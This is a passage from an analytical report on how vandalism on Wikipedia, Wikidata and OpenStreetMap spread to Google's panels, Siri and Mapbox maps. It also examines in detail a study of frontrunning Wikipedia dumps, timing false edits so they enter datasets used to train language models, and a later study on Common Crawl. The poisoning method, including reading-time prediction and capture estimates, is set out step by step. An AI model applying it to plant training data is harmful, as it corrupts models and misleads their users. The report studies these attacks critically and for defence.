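The Wikimedia Foundation confirmed in a statement that the panel drew on a vandalised version of the article, but said the vandalism "was not visible to Wikipedia readers in the text of the article". Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* reproduces the statement in full.

The foundation didn't explain where the word was. Poynter describes an addition to the party's "ideology section", which suggests the infobox, the table of basic facts at the side of many articles. An infobox consists of named fields, such as a party's leader or ideology, which programs can read easily. If the word appeared there, an attentive reader could have found it, and the foundation meant only that the article's prose didn't contain it. Or the word may have been in the page's source but not on the screen. For example, a link can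 display one phrase and lead to a page with a different title, and a page can contain comments that are visible only to people editing it. The foundation's mention of a link to Nazism would fit a disguised link, but doesn't prove there was one.

In either case, fewer readers would have noticed the damage, because they can't come across a word by chance, as Cobb thought they often did, if it isn't on the screen. Patrollers can still find it, because a diff compares the source of two revisions, including the parts that readers don't see. But if patrollers miss it in the first few minutes, only someone who opens the source or checks the history is likely to find it. This may be why "Nazism" lasted six days on the page of a large political party during an election campaign. Someone removed it the day before the scandal began.

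An editor could also have found the vandalism by checking the vandal's other edits, a method that works even when the damage isn't visible. Quartz looked at other edits from the same IP address and found that the user had added "Fascism, Promoting Racism" to the stated purpose of Turning Point USA, a right-wing nonprofit.

Page views, the measure that Priedhorsky and colleagues used, are also a poor guide to harm when the damage is hidden. People could open this article without seeing the word, while Google displayed it to everyone who searched for the party.

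People who saw the panel would have found it hard to get it corrected. Zarasophos cites a 2017 study in which half of the participants attributed such panels' contents to Google rather than Wikipedia. The word was already gone from the Wikipedia article by 31 May, so anyone who went there that day would have found nothing to correct. McCarthy and the reporters got a response from Google within hours, but less prominent people may not. A Wikipedia editor who commented under Zarasophos's article had reported one mistake in a panel many times without result.

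Siri, Apple's voice assistant, later repeated vandalism from another place where few readers look. It called Israel's president, Reuven Rivlin, the president of the "Zionist occupation state", according to Ynetnews' *Apple’s Siri calls Rivlin 'president of Zionist occupation state’*. The Daily Wire traced the title to Wikidata, where a user had entered it at about 11 a.m. on a Saturday and an editor had reverted it that afternoon. Siri reportedly went on using a stored copy, though the only evidence for this was what a handful of Apple specialists said on social media.

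### "What is an Indian?"

An earlier Siri answer seems to have lasted much longer. For two months, some iPhone users noticed that Siri answered the question "What is an Indian?" with racist stereotypes. In the BuzzFeed News report *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer*, Krishna matched the answer to an edit made to Wikipedia's article "Indian" on 8 June 2017. The same account also changed the articles on Diwali and carbonara that day.

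Siri's answer included the offensive text but linked to a blank Wikipedia page, so Siri was probably using an earlier copy of the page, as Krishna also concluded.

Krishna doesn't report when an editor reverted the text, so the length of Siri's delay is uncertain. If the revert came within minutes or hours, as it does with most obvious vandalism, Siri's copy outlasted the edit by roughly two months or more. If the text stayed in the Wikipedia article for weeks, the delay was shorter. Krishna asked Apple how often it updated Siri's answers, but Krishna's article doesn't include a reply or describe how the answer was eventually corrected. Apple may have updated its copy infrequently. Or its program may have checked the page again, found it blank, and kept the last version that contained any text. In that case, the answer could have lasted indefinitely, however often the program checked.

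### A picture that kept changing

On 22 November 2018, Siri showed a picture of a penis instead of Donald Trump's portrait when people asked who he was or how old he was. Blumenthal (2018), in *Don't ask Siri about Donald Trump today*, credits The Verge with spotting the error first, and reproduced it on an iPhone that evening.

The picture came from an edit war, in which people repeatedly undo each other's changes. A Wikipedia administrator described it for iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*. For about 2 hours and 5 minutes, three accounts kept inserting the picture into Trump's article and other editors kept restoring the portrait. Griffin (2018) noted in *Asking Siri for information about Donald Trump shows explicit image* that editing of the page was already restricted. But Wikipedia locked two of the three accounts as compromised, meaning that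 someone had probably taken them over, which may be how the vandals got past the restriction. Administrators then limited editing to themselves until 24 November and hid the vandalised revisions, so the public can see from the page history that those revisions existed but not what they contained.

Siri's picture changed back and forth as well. The administrator took this to mean that Siri was reading Wikipedia more or less in real time. 9to5Mac thought instead that Siri had read the page while it was vandalized and hadn't yet fetched the corrected version. The site also noticed that Siri showed the picture only in some regions.

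If a single copy went from the false picture to the portrait and back during the edit war, Siri must have read the page at least three times in 125 minutes, or at least about once an hour if the readings were evenly spaced. But Apple may have kept several regional copies and refreshed them at different times, so one user could get the portrait while another got the false picture, even if each copy rarely changed. The reports don't give clock times for individual edits, so Siri's answers can't be matched to particular revisions. Near-live reading is the simpler explanation for the changing picture, but the evidence for it is one administrator's inference.

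Later that Thursday, without waiting for Siri's results to update on their own, Apple switched off pictures for these questions. Siri instead gave people web links and an answer about Trump's age from the reference service Wolfram Alpha. KHOU, a Texas television station that carried an updated version of Blumenthal's story, reported that Apple had fixed the problem by Friday morning.

### Stored and near-live copies

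If the false picture was on Trump's page for half of the edit war, or about 62 minutes, a service that read the page every minute would almost certainly have shown the picture, in several short stretches. A service that read the page once a day would have had a 4.3% chance of copying the picture, but would then have shown it for 24 hours.

Near-live reading and stored copies also differ in who can correct an error. When an assistant reads Wikipedia almost live, any editor who restores the portrait also corrects the assistant within moments. With a stored copy, the editor can only fix the page and wait. An editor removed "Nazism" on 30 May, but the panel still showed it the next morning. A stored copy does give the company time to check new text before using it, which Google says its systems do. A program that passes on each page as soon as it reads it has almost no time to check.

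These cases don't show how often either kind of service repeats false text. They became news because the answers were outrageous and people posted screenshots of them. A wrong birth year in the same panel might never have drawn a complaint, and a stored copy could have lasted until the next refresh.

When a device reads a page almost live, an attacker can also sometimes predict when it will do so. Griffin recalls that in 2017 a Burger King advertising campaign set off people's Google Home speakers, and someone changed Wikipedia's article on the Whopper to claim that the burger contained cyanide. If an advertisement makes devices look up a page, an attacker can use the advertisement's timing to predict when they will read it, as frontrunning requires.

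Google's panel may now pick up edits much faster than the 2018 case could show. Onyx Digital's *The correction runs on a different clock* reports that in August 2026 the panel repeated a false report of the death of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that had been on Wikipedia for only 41 minutes. The only source is this blog post, but a once-a-day reading would have had less than a 3% chance of catching an edit that short.

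## A reverted OpenStreetMap edit appears on Mapbox maps, August 2018

In August 2018, Mapbox, an American company that supplies maps to other companies' apps, published an antisemitic name for New York City 20 days after volunteers had removed it from OpenStreetMap. This happened even though Mapbox had people review changes before publishing them. As far as outsiders know, Google and Apple repeated vandalism without a person checking it first.

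The source was OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that anyone can edit. It began in Britain in 2004 because free geographic data was hard to get, according to Mapbox's *A Look at OpenStreetMap*. The map consists of objects, such as points and lines, which can have tags, such as a name. Each object also has a version number that rises with every edit, as Tempelmeier and Demidova explain in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2022), so a version is much like a wiki revision. Edits go live immediately, and volunteers watch for damage. Even in 2022, OpenStreetMap had no automatic vandalism detector of its own equivalent to ClueBot NG or otherwise.

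Mapbox combined OpenStreetMap with other data, using more than 130 datasets in all. Apps with Mapbox maps had over 420 million monthly users, according to VentureBeat.

### Two hours on the source, four hours in the apps

On 10 August 2018 an OpenStreetMap user renamed New York City "Jewtropolis" and gave several landmarks neo-Nazi names, according to *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox*, a post on the map blog The Map Room. Volunteers repaired the damage "within 2 hours" and blocked the user, according to OpenStreetMap's statement *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018). The statement doesn't give exact times, so two hours is an upper limit.

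Volunteers didn't always react so fast. *Responding to vandalism* (Erikipati, 2017) reports that in March 2017 a new user renamed Central Park and added a fictional lake to it, and that the edits lasted two days. *Paris is a bicycle shop* (PlaneMad, 2017) reports that in the same month someone changed the name of Paris to "France" and tagged it as a bicycle shop, and that the vandalism was reverted after 27 hours. Erikipati worked for Mapbox, and a member of Mapbox's data team reverted the Paris edit. Mapbox was therefore helping to patrol OpenStreetMap, whose data it copied.

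Mapbox's checks flagged the New York edit on 16 August, but a reviewer approved it by mistake. The Map Room doesn't give a separate date for the approval. The name reached Mapbox's public map two weeks after the flag, at 08:30 UTC on 30 August. It stayed there for four hours, according to Mapbox's chief executive, Gundersen, in *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, the company's analysis of the incident. He wrote that Mapbox fixed the map 57 minutes after a customer reported the problem.

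Some phones could have shown the slur for longer because they had stored parts of the map. Online maps load in small squares called tiles, with different tiles for each zoom level, so a phone can hold old and new tiles at once. This may be why some Snapchat users could switch between the two names by zooming in and out, as Gizmodo's *Anti-Semitic Vandalism Lists New York as ‘Jewtropolis’ on Snapchat, CitiBike, and More* describes.

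Some news reports give a much shorter exposure. The Associated Press story by Villarreal (2018), *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*, gives "less than an hour", and Bloomberg's *‘Digital Graffiti’ on Mapbox Highlights the Pitfalls of Open Data* (2018) gives roughly an hour. The reporters probably confused Mapbox's response time with the total exposure. In its first statement, *Response to Hate Speech Attack*, Mapbox said only that its team removed the name within an hour. VentureBeat put the exposure at about 5 to 9 a.m. Eastern time, which is close to Gundersen's four hours. If the four hours ended with the fix, the slur was on the map for about three hours before the customer's report.

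### What Mapbox's review caught and missed

Two weeks before the edit, Mapbox gave a talk about its checks at State of the Map, OpenStreetMap's annual conference. An announcement by manoharuss (2018), *Validation talk at SOTM Milan*, quoted a summary that promised "bulletproof protection" against daily vandalism and beginners' mistakes. According to the slides, *Can we validate every change on OSM* (Mapbox, 2018), the company grouped each day's changes, checked them by machine and then by hand, and only then applied them to its own map. The software looked for profanity in 100 languages, labels unlikely to be place names, and drastic changes to stable features.

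According to Mapbox's own analysis, its review tool marked the New York edit as significant because it changed a major feature. The tool didn't treat the word "Jew" as an additional risk, since the word is common in valid labels. A person still had to recognise the slur, so Gundersen overstated the software's role when he told Bloomberg that "the AI caught all of this".

On an average day, Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 map changes and blocked around 50 acts of vandalism from OpenStreetMap. In its first statement, however, Mapbox said its software had flagged 70,000 changes a day for human review. The conference slides give 80,000 daily changes, all reviewed, of which Mapbox flagged only 1,000 to 2,000. The 70,000 therefore probably included every change in the review system, most of them harmless.

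The two daily averages imply about one blocked act of vandalism for every 1,400 changes. A reviewer who approved everything would almost always be right, which makes it hard to stay alert. The slides report over 99% accuracy for selected cases, but even a 1% failure rate on 50 acts of vandalism a day would put one on the map every two days. In this case, the same user had attempted more than 80 changes. Mapbox's software quarantined them all, and only the change to the city's name got through.

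One reviewer's approval was enough to override the quarantine. The July slides had described expert mappers double-checking each review, but Gundersen concluded in August that the system had allowed a human to be "a single point of failure". Gundersen doesn't say whether the second check failed or never took place. Mapbox did not yet know why the reviewer had approved such an obvious slur. It suspended the reviewing system while it investigated, locked map updates during an audit, and promised redundant reviews.

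A second reviewer would probably have rejected this name. A plausible but false street name is harder to catch, because two reviewers who have never seen the street could both approve it. Someone who lives there may already have corrected it on OpenStreetMap, but none of the remedies in Gundersen's initial analysis involves checking whether the source has changed since Mapbox copied it.

### The same slur on Wikimedia's maps

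The Wikimedia Foundation also makes maps from OpenStreetMap data, and it published the slur much sooner than Mapbox did. On 11 August a user reported in a Wikimedia Phabricator task, *is showing old vandalized version of OSM* (2018), that Wikimedia's maps still displayed the slur after OpenStreetMap had fixed the name.

The foundation's copy fetched new map data once a day, starting at around 1:30 a.m., and took about six hours to redraw most of the tiles. Its servers then cached each finished tile for 24 hours. An engineer thought the 11 August update had brought in the slur and the next day's update had brought in the correction, but had no precise timeline.

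By the afternoon of 12 August the newly drawn tiles were correct, but some users were still getting old ones. The engineer cleared the whole cache at 15:43 UTC. If the engineer's dates are right and the update times are also in UTC, the slur was on Wikimedia's maps for at most about 38 hours. If the engineer had not cleared the cache, some old tiles could have lasted until the next morning.

| Date in 2018 | OpenStreetMap | Wikimedia's maps | Mapbox |
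|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | A user renames New York City; volunteers revert the edit within two hours | | |
| 11 August | Correct name | Daily update probably brings in the slur; a user reports it | |
| 12 August | Correct name | Daily update probably brings in the correction; an engineer clears the cache | |
| 16 August | Correct name | Correct name | Software flags the edit; a reviewer approves it then or later |
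| 30 August | Correct name | Correct name | The slur appears for about four hours |

A system that reads OpenStreetMap once a day has at most a one-in-twelve chance of catching a randomly timed edit that lasts two hours, so Wikimedia was unlucky. The next update replaced the slur with the corrected name, without anyone at the foundation having to recognise it.

The cache slowed the recovery. Someone asked in the task why the cache lasted 24 hours when one hour might be enough, and the engineer answered that the reason was mostly historical. Clearing the whole cache put a heavy load on the map servers, but response times rose only slightly. OpenStreetMap had a similar problem with its own map tiles in April 2024. In the forum thread *The "OSM Standard tile layer" looks wrong (white lines, abusive comments etc.)*, an operator describes setting the delivery network to reject tiles drawn before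 the revert. Even then, users might need to reload the page to remove damaged tiles stored in their browsers.

### Why 20 days gave no protection

Mapbox had far more time than Wikimedia to pick up the correction. The correct name had been back on OpenStreetMap for more than five days when its software flagged the edit on 16 August, but Mapbox still published the slur two weeks later. It can't have applied the revert to the queued edit, or the reviewer's mistake would not have affected the map.

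A waiting period helps only if the system uses it to pick up later corrections. Mapbox's delay gave its reviewers time to judge the edit, but Mapbox did not update the copy they were judging. The edit had to last on OpenStreetMap only until Mapbox copied the data, less than two hours later. If Mapbox had checked OpenStreetMap again just before publication, the edit would have had to last 20 days.

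It is unclear what happened to the revert inside Mapbox's system. Gundersen's analysis covers the failed review but doesn't mention the revert. The revert may have entered the queue as a separate change and got stuck there, or the software may have compared the restored name with Mapbox's public map, which still had the correct name, and found nothing to update. Both explanations are guesses, but either would have allowed the approved slur to reach the public map later.

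There is also some doubt about how Mapbox got the edit. On the morning of 30 August, BuzzFeed News found the correct name on OpenStreetMap and the slur on Mapbox's demonstration map, and suggested that Mapbox had copied vandalised data. weeklyOSM (2018), a newsletter about OpenStreetMap, stated that Mapbox had fetched the data during the two hours before the revert.

That fits the daily comparisons in Mapbox's slides, which would miss an edit made and reverted between two readings. Wikimedia's daily update also seems to have included the slur, which suggests that it was still in OpenStreetMap when at least one service read the data. But Gundersen writes that Mapbox reviewed "all edits" from OpenStreetMap. If Mapbox collected every edit separately, as a full-history dump does, it would have received the slur however quickly volunteers reverted it.

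Nelson de Oliveira, speaking for OpenStreetMap's Data Working Group, which handles vandalism and disputes between mappers, blamed data users who were "still using an old copy" (Ars Technica, via TechSpot, 2018). The same vandal had also renamed bridges and tunnels, however, and an old copy alone doesn't explain why only one of the edits appeared. Mapbox says its reviewers blocked the other edits and approved this one, which does explain it.

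OpenStreetMap's statement also blamed "delayed processing" at Mapbox. This is true but incomplete, because the delay wouldn't have mattered if Mapbox had used the time to check whether the edit had been reverted. Faster processing could even have put the slur in the apps earlier, as happened on Wikimedia's maps.

The Data Working Group discussed the problem two weeks after the incident. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2018 09 13* (2018), a prominent user of the data, unnamed in the minutes, had asked for details of reverts. The group decided to send that user a link to an experimental public list of large reverts. It also worried that publicising reverts would give trolls something to aim for.

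A list of large reverts could easily omit a change to one street name. Smaller ones are hard to find automatically because OpenStreetMap doesn't record exactly which changeset, or batch of edits, a revert corrects. Tempelmeier and Demidova had to develop a procedure to work this out when they collected more than 18,000 examples of vandalism from five years of edits. Mapbox could have checked the New York label more simply, by comparing the version number in its queue with the one on OpenStreetMap. If OpenStreetMap's was higher, someone had changed the label since Mapbox copied it, and the reviewer needed to look at the newer version before approving the old one.

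## The 2022 study of edits timed to Wikipedia's dumps

Frontrunning a wiki means editing a page just before it is due to be copied. The term comes from finance, where it means trading just ahead of a large order that the trader knows is coming. Frontrunning depends less on luck than the 2018 renaming of New York City did, since nothing suggests that the vandal knew when Mapbox or Wikimedia's maps would next copy the data. In 2022 researchers studied how well an outsider could have frontrun Wikipedia's dumps. They estimated that if someone had made one timed edit to every article on English Wikipedia, at least 6.5% of those edits would have ended up in the dump.

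Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and eight colleagues posted the results in 2023 in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, and published them in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Part of the paper is about Wikipedia, and the rest is about image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys such a domain can put different pictures there. The paper's figure of $60 to control 0.01% of a large dataset is the cost of that attack, not of the one on Wikipedia.

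The researchers tested only the image attack on a trained model. They swapped 1,000 images per target in their own copy of a dataset and trained a model on it. The model put 60% of the target pictures in a wrong category that the researchers had chosen. In a second test, a filter wrongly flagged about 90% of the harmless target pictures as unsafe. For Wikipedia, the researchers estimated only whether false text would get into the dump, and didn't train a language model on the altered text.

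### How the dumps read pages in 2022

English Wikipedia's dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and this schedule was publicly known. In August 2022, a bot operator called The Anome asked on Wikimedia Phabricator for the second dump to start on the 15th instead, because the uneven gaps gave every other run of the bot about twice as much work.

A dump has a date, but the software took nearly a day to produce it and could read two articles many hours apart. The software sorted Wikipedia's pages by number and split the list into parts. A separate program worked through each part in order, and all the programs ran at the same time. According to Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ*, there were 27 parts because the machine had 32 processor cores and some jobs failed when it ran 32 at once. The dump could therefore include an evening edit to one article but miss an edit made to another that morning.

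Vigna found two articles duplicated in the February 2016 dump, a side effect of this design. One was "Total Nonstop Action", which editors had moved back and forth between two titles that morning. An engineer found the title in two of the dump's 27 parts and concluded that the programs had seen the database at slightly different times. Fixing this would have required one consistent view of the database for the whole run, which wasn't feasible with the existing software. A user reported the same fault in the April 2020 dump.

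The software also read each page in two steps. According to the FAQ, it first listed pages and revisions without their text, then used the lists to fetch the text. The first step therefore determined which revision the dump would contain. If an editor reverted the false mayor's name between the two steps, the software would still fetch the text containing it, because that revision was on the list.

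Carlini and colleagues plotted edits from around 1 June 2022 to show the order in which the program read pages. Each dot was an edit, with the page's number along the bottom and the time of the edit up the side. Dots were blue if the dump included the edit and orange if it missed it. Within each part, the border between blue and orange rose in an almost straight line, because the program read pages at a nearly constant speed. At the start of the next part, the border dropped back to the time the dump began, which gave the plot a sawtooth pattern.

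The steady speed made the reading times predictable. A page keeps its number when people edit it, and new pages get higher numbers, so most articles stayed at roughly the same place in the queue from one dump to the next.

### Working out when a past dump read each page

The dumps didn't record when the software read each page, so the researchers had to infer the times by comparing each dump with Wikipedia's public history, which gives the time of every edit. If a dump contains Monday's edit to an article but not Thursday's, the software read the article at some point in between. This is a poor estimate for a single page, since edits are often several days apart and the whole dump took less than a day.

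The order of the pages allows a much better estimate. Suppose one program reads pages 100, 101 and 102 in that order. The dump includes an edit made to page 100 at 14:02 but not an edit made to page 102 at 14:40. Nobody has edited page 101 for a month. The program must have read page 100 after 14:02 and page 102 before 14:40, so it read page 101 between those times, even though page 101's own history doesn't show when it was read.

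Let *rᵢ* be the time at which the program read page *i*. The lower limit, *lowᵢ*, is the time of the latest included edit to page *i* or to any earlier page in the same part. The upper limit, *highᵢ*, is the time of the earliest missing edit to page *i* or to any later page in that part. Then

lowᵢ ≤ rᵢ < highᵢ

The limits can be far apart on a wiki with few edits, but they are close together where people edit often, because frequently edited pages provide many clues about neighbouring pages.

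Carlini and colleagues then fitted a straight line through the intervals in each part, which gave one estimated reading time per page. Nobody had recorded the true times, so they couldn't check the estimates against them. Instead, they measured the distance from each estimate to the farther end of its interval, which is the largest error the estimate could have. This distance averaged 27 minutes. The average true error must have been smaller, but we can't tell by how much.

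### Predicting the next dump

Wikimedia published the start time of each dump while it was running. The researchers assumed the software would reach each page after about the same delay as in the previous dump. To test this, they compared their predictions with the times they later worked out from the new dump's contents. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes.

That comparison is between two estimates, so their errors can add up. The researchers allowed roughly 30 minutes for each error and concluded that an outsider could have come within an hour of the true reading time on average. They called this conservative, which seems fair because the first error is a maximum and the two would sometimes cancel out.

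The software also tended to reach pages a little earlier than predicted, because each dump ran slightly faster than the one before. (According to the caption of the paper's chart of these errors, the predictions came too early, but the explanation in the text only makes sense if they came too late.) A small change in speed hardly affects pages near the beginning of a part, but the error grows as the run continues. If a dump runs 2% faster than the last one, the software will be 24 minutes ahead of the prediction when it reads a page that it previously reached after 20 hours.

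Predicting a time that is too late matters more than predicting one that is too early by the same amount. An edit made somewhat early may still be there when the page is read for the dump, but an edit made even a minute after the page is read can't be in that dump.

### The lower bound

The researchers wanted a figure they could defend without knowing the true reading times, so they counted an edit as captured only if it was made before the earliest reading time consistent with the evidence and lasted until after the latest.

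Let *r̂ᵢ* be the predicted reading time of page *i*. In the calculation, an imaginary editor changes each page at that time plus an adjustment *a*, which is the same for every page and corrects for the bias in the predictions. The time of the edit is then

eᵢ = r̂ᵢ + a

and the estimated share of edits in the dump is

A(a) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [eᵢ ≤ lowᵢ] × S(highᵢ − eᵢ)

where *N* is the number of pages. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. S is the survival function, so the last term is the share of edits that remain in place from the time of the edit until the latest possible reading. (Carlini and colleagues write it as one minus the probability of a revert, which comes to the same thing.)

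This method is strict. For example, the program read page 101 at some point between 14:02 and 14:40. An edit made at 13:50 passes the first test but then has to last 50 minutes, until 14:40. About a third of the reverts in the researchers' data took longer than that, so the page adds about a third of a capture to the total. If an editor reverted the edit at 14:35, the edit would count as a failure, even though the program might have copied it at 14:20. An edit made at 14:10 adds nothing to the total, even though the program might not have reached the page until 14:30.

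Changing *a* improves one term at the expense of the other. Earlier edits are more likely to beat the program to the page, but they have to survive for longer. The researchers tried a range of values and kept the best result:

max A(a) = 0.065

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* states that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents "absent any other defensive measures". In slides for a talk on the paper, Carlini put the figure at more than 5%.

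The 6.5% figure is the average chance of success for one edit per page, taken over all the pages in the calculation. It doesn't mean that a particular 6.5% of articles are vulnerable and the rest are safe, or that 6.5% of any real dump was false.

### Why the bound is so much lower than 32%

The 6.5% figure at first seems too low given the other results. If an outsider could time an edit to within an hour of when the dump read the page, and 32% of reverts took longer than an hour, the dump should have captured roughly a third of the edits.

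But the 32% applies only to edits made before the reading, since an edit made just after it has no chance, however long it lasts. The uncertainty about each reading time also counts twice in the bound, because an edit has to come before the whole interval and then outlast it. If edits that came before the interval went on to survive at the one-hour rate of 32%, a result of 6.5% would mean that only about one page in five had an edit that came early enough (0.065/0.32). Many of the other edits would probably have reached the page in time, but the researchers couldn't prove it, so they counted them as failures.

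Even so, the bound looks low compared with the rest of the data. About 10% of the reverts took more than a day, which is longer than the whole dump. Allowing a full day for prediction errors should therefore have left about 10% of the edits in place when the program arrived. Carlini and colleagues don't give the value of *a* that produced the best result, or the range they tried. Perhaps they tried only small adjustments. A lower bound is still valid if it is lower than necessary, but this one shouldn't be taken as a best guess.

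It also doesn't show how much difference the timing made. The researchers thought that randomly timed edits were unlikely to affect a dump, on the grounds that editors revert most vandalism within minutes. Their own figures leave more room for doubt. With dumps on the 1st and 20th, the gaps between readings were about 19 and 11 days, or 30 days for the two together. For an edit made at a random moment, the chance of capture is the average of S(t) over both gaps. In a daily reading cycle that average lies between 11% and 33%, as calculated earlier from the same revert times, and this covers edits made in the last day before each dump. For the remaining 28 days, S(t) is somewhere between 0 and 0.10. The limits are therefore

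lower limit: (2 × 0.11) / 30 ≈ 0.7%

upper limit: (2 × 0.33 + 28 × 0.10) / 30 ≈ 11.5%

The 6.5% falls inside this range, so it doesn't by itself show that a timed edit does better than a random one. The evidence for timing comes from the survival function, which gives an edit made within the hour before the reading at least a 32% chance of still being there, nearly three times the upper limit for a random edit.

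All of these figures depend on the revert times, which have the weaknesses described earlier. The bound is conservative about when the dump read each page, but those weaknesses still affect its estimate of how long a damaging edit lasts. It also applies the same survival function to every page, although some articles have many watchers and others have almost none.

### Wikipedia in other languages

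The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 of the 39 non-English languages in Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia text that developers often use to train multilingual models. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they couldn't get the dumps for the period, and Tagalog because it had too little data.

The bound was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 languages. It ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The typical difference from English was therefore small, but the most exposed language had a bound almost four times the English one.

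Carlini and colleagues attribute the higher figures for smaller Wikipedias mainly to more predictable dumps. A small wiki takes less time to copy, so errors in the predicted speed have less time to build up. If a dump takes an hour and runs 2% faster than last time, no page is read more than about 72 seconds ahead of the prediction, compared with 24 minutes for a page 20 hours into an English dump. A small wiki also changes less between dumps, so the speed is steadier. Smaller Wikipedias may also have fewer patrollers and leave damage in place for longer, but that isn't the explanation Carlini and colleagues give.

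The researchers suggest that this may be why some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had results close to those of the English one. They also name Danish, but Danish Wikipedia is much smaller than the other two, so size alone can't explain the similarity.

A wiki with a low figure may still have been vulnerable. The Slovak and Slovenian editions had very small bounds, which the researchers attributed to slow editing. Few edits give few clues about when the software read each page, so the intervals are wide, and almost no imaginary edit can be made before an interval starts and survive until it ends. The dumps of these wikis may have been just as predictable as those of other small editions, but the researchers couldn't prove it with this method.

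Differences in how the researchers detected reverts make the languages harder to compare. For each language, they compiled a list of words that editors use when they undo something, starting from the English word "reversion" and the abbreviation "rv", which some tools and editors use in other languages too. They then checked samples of edit summaries to see whether each word marked reverts. None of them was an active contributor to any Wikipedia, and they expected the lists to be imperfect. They noted that the lists caught only some of the reverts, many of them automated. Bots tend to act fast, so if the lists caught mostly bot reverts in one language and mostly human reverts in another, damage would appear to be repaired faster in the first even if it wasn't.

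The 35 figures therefore support a general conclusion better than a ranking. English Wikipedia wasn't the only edition with predictable dumps, and many smaller editions appear to have been at least as exposed. Planted text could also have greater consequences in those editions, because multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedias.

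### What the estimate leaves out

The researchers never tested a timed edit. They didn't want to harm Wikipedia's editors, so they made no changes to the site and interacted with it only to download official data. They told researchers at Wikimedia about the vulnerability, and later about the defences they recommended. The Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out.

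This was the right way to treat volunteers who had not agreed to take part, but it means the result is only a calculation. Nobody has shown from start to finish that an outsider could predict when a page will be read, save a false statement, and find it in the next dump. The separate steps are well supported, since the revert times come from 18 months of real edits and the reading times come from real dumps. But nobody has tested whether edits made for this purpose would last as long as the edits in the data.

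Planted edits might not get into the dumps as often as the study calculates, especially if there were many of them. The calculation treats each edit as if it were the only one, and it ignores limits on how fast an account can edit and administrators' blocks on vandals. Carlini and colleagues write that such measures would probably keep anyone from reaching 6.5%, and that the much higher rates in some other languages are "unlikely to ever happen". The calculation also doesn't account for edits that a filter rejects before they appear, or for pages that new users can't edit.

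These omissions matter most for an attempt to alter a large share of the encyclopedia. The researchers point out that 6.5% is orders of magnitude more than earlier poisoning attacks needed, some of which worked with as little as 0.001% of the training data. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier attacks were mostly on image models and the 6.5% assumes an edit to every article. At that success rate, someone would have to edit about one article in every 650 to get false text into just 0.01% of articles. English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so patrollers would be very likely to notice the thousands of bad edits this would require in about a day.

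Planting a single false statement, such as the wrong name for a mayor, takes only one edit. Limits on the number of edits therefore make little difference, and the outcome depends on whether that edit survives.

Another weakness is that the researchers chose the best value of *a* after seeing the results, which a real outsider couldn't have done. They describe this as a way to "cheat" but don't consider it a major limitation, because older dumps would give a good idea of the right value. They are probably correct, since choosing one number for a very large set of pages carried little risk of fitting it to chance patterns. The more serious risk is that the next dump might speed up by a different amount, or slow down, which would make an adjustment based on past dumps wrong for a great many pages at once.

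Other choices made the estimate too low. The researchers counted only one attempt per article, although a real vandal might try again after a revert. They also assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever the reading time was uncertain. Since some of the errors raise the figure and others lower it, and nobody has measured most of them, there is no reliable way to adjust 6.5% to a realistic success rate.

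The researchers could have tested the survival function against real captures without editing Wikipedia. A dump shows which revision of each page it contains, and the page's later history shows whether someone soon reverted that revision. Counting the quickly reverted revisions in the dumps would also show how much ordinary vandalism they had already captured by accident, but the paper doesn't include such a count. For the image datasets, the researchers did look for signs that somebody had already bought expired domains to swap the pictures, and found none. They don't report a similar search for suspiciously timed edits on Wikipedia.

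The 6.5% is best read as an estimate of what was feasible with the 2022 dumps. Wikimedia has since dropped the mid-month dump and begun publishing files produced by new software, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), so the old prediction errors can't be assumed to apply to current dumps.

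## Planted comments and Common Crawl, 2026: what survives after a page is read

The 2022 estimate covers false text only until it enters a dump. Developers then extract plain text from the pages they collect, discard most of it and train on a selection of the rest, so a planted sentence can still drop out after a program has copied it. In July 2026, five researchers estimated how often planted text gets through these later steps. They studied comments on ordinary web pages, not wiki edits, and took the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

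### When Common Crawl reads a page

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has operated since 2007 and makes its archive freely available, according to PPC Land's *common crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Many language models are trained mostly on this archive. It supplied 76% of the main training text described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which covers a more recent model, combines three collections derived from Common Crawl.

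Common Crawl releases a new crawl every month and reports that the one for November 2026 contains 2.2 billion pages. The crawls start on different days of the month and vary in length. The December 2025 crawl ran from 4 to 17 December (Common Crawl, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025), the June 2026 crawl from 2 to 18 June (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), and the August 2026 crawl from 7 to 20 August (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The July crawl took longer, from the 7th to the 25th.

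Someone who knew these dates still wouldn't know when the crawler would read a particular page, or whether it would read it that month at all. According to Common Crawl (2026), the crawler estimates how fast each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. About a third of the pages in the August crawl, 0.7 billion, were at addresses it had never visited. Wikipedia's 2022 dumps were much easier to predict.

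The Wikipedia revert times give an idea of how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose someone makes a damaging edit at the start of a 14-day crawl, and the crawler is equally likely to read the page at any moment in those 14 days. The chance of capture is then the average of S(t) over the 14 days. For the first day that average lies between 11% and 33%, as calculated earlier, and afterwards S(t) is somewhere between 0 and 0.10. The limits are

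lower limit: 0.11 / 14 ≈ 0.8%

upper limit: (0.33 + 13 × 0.10) / 14 ≈ 12%

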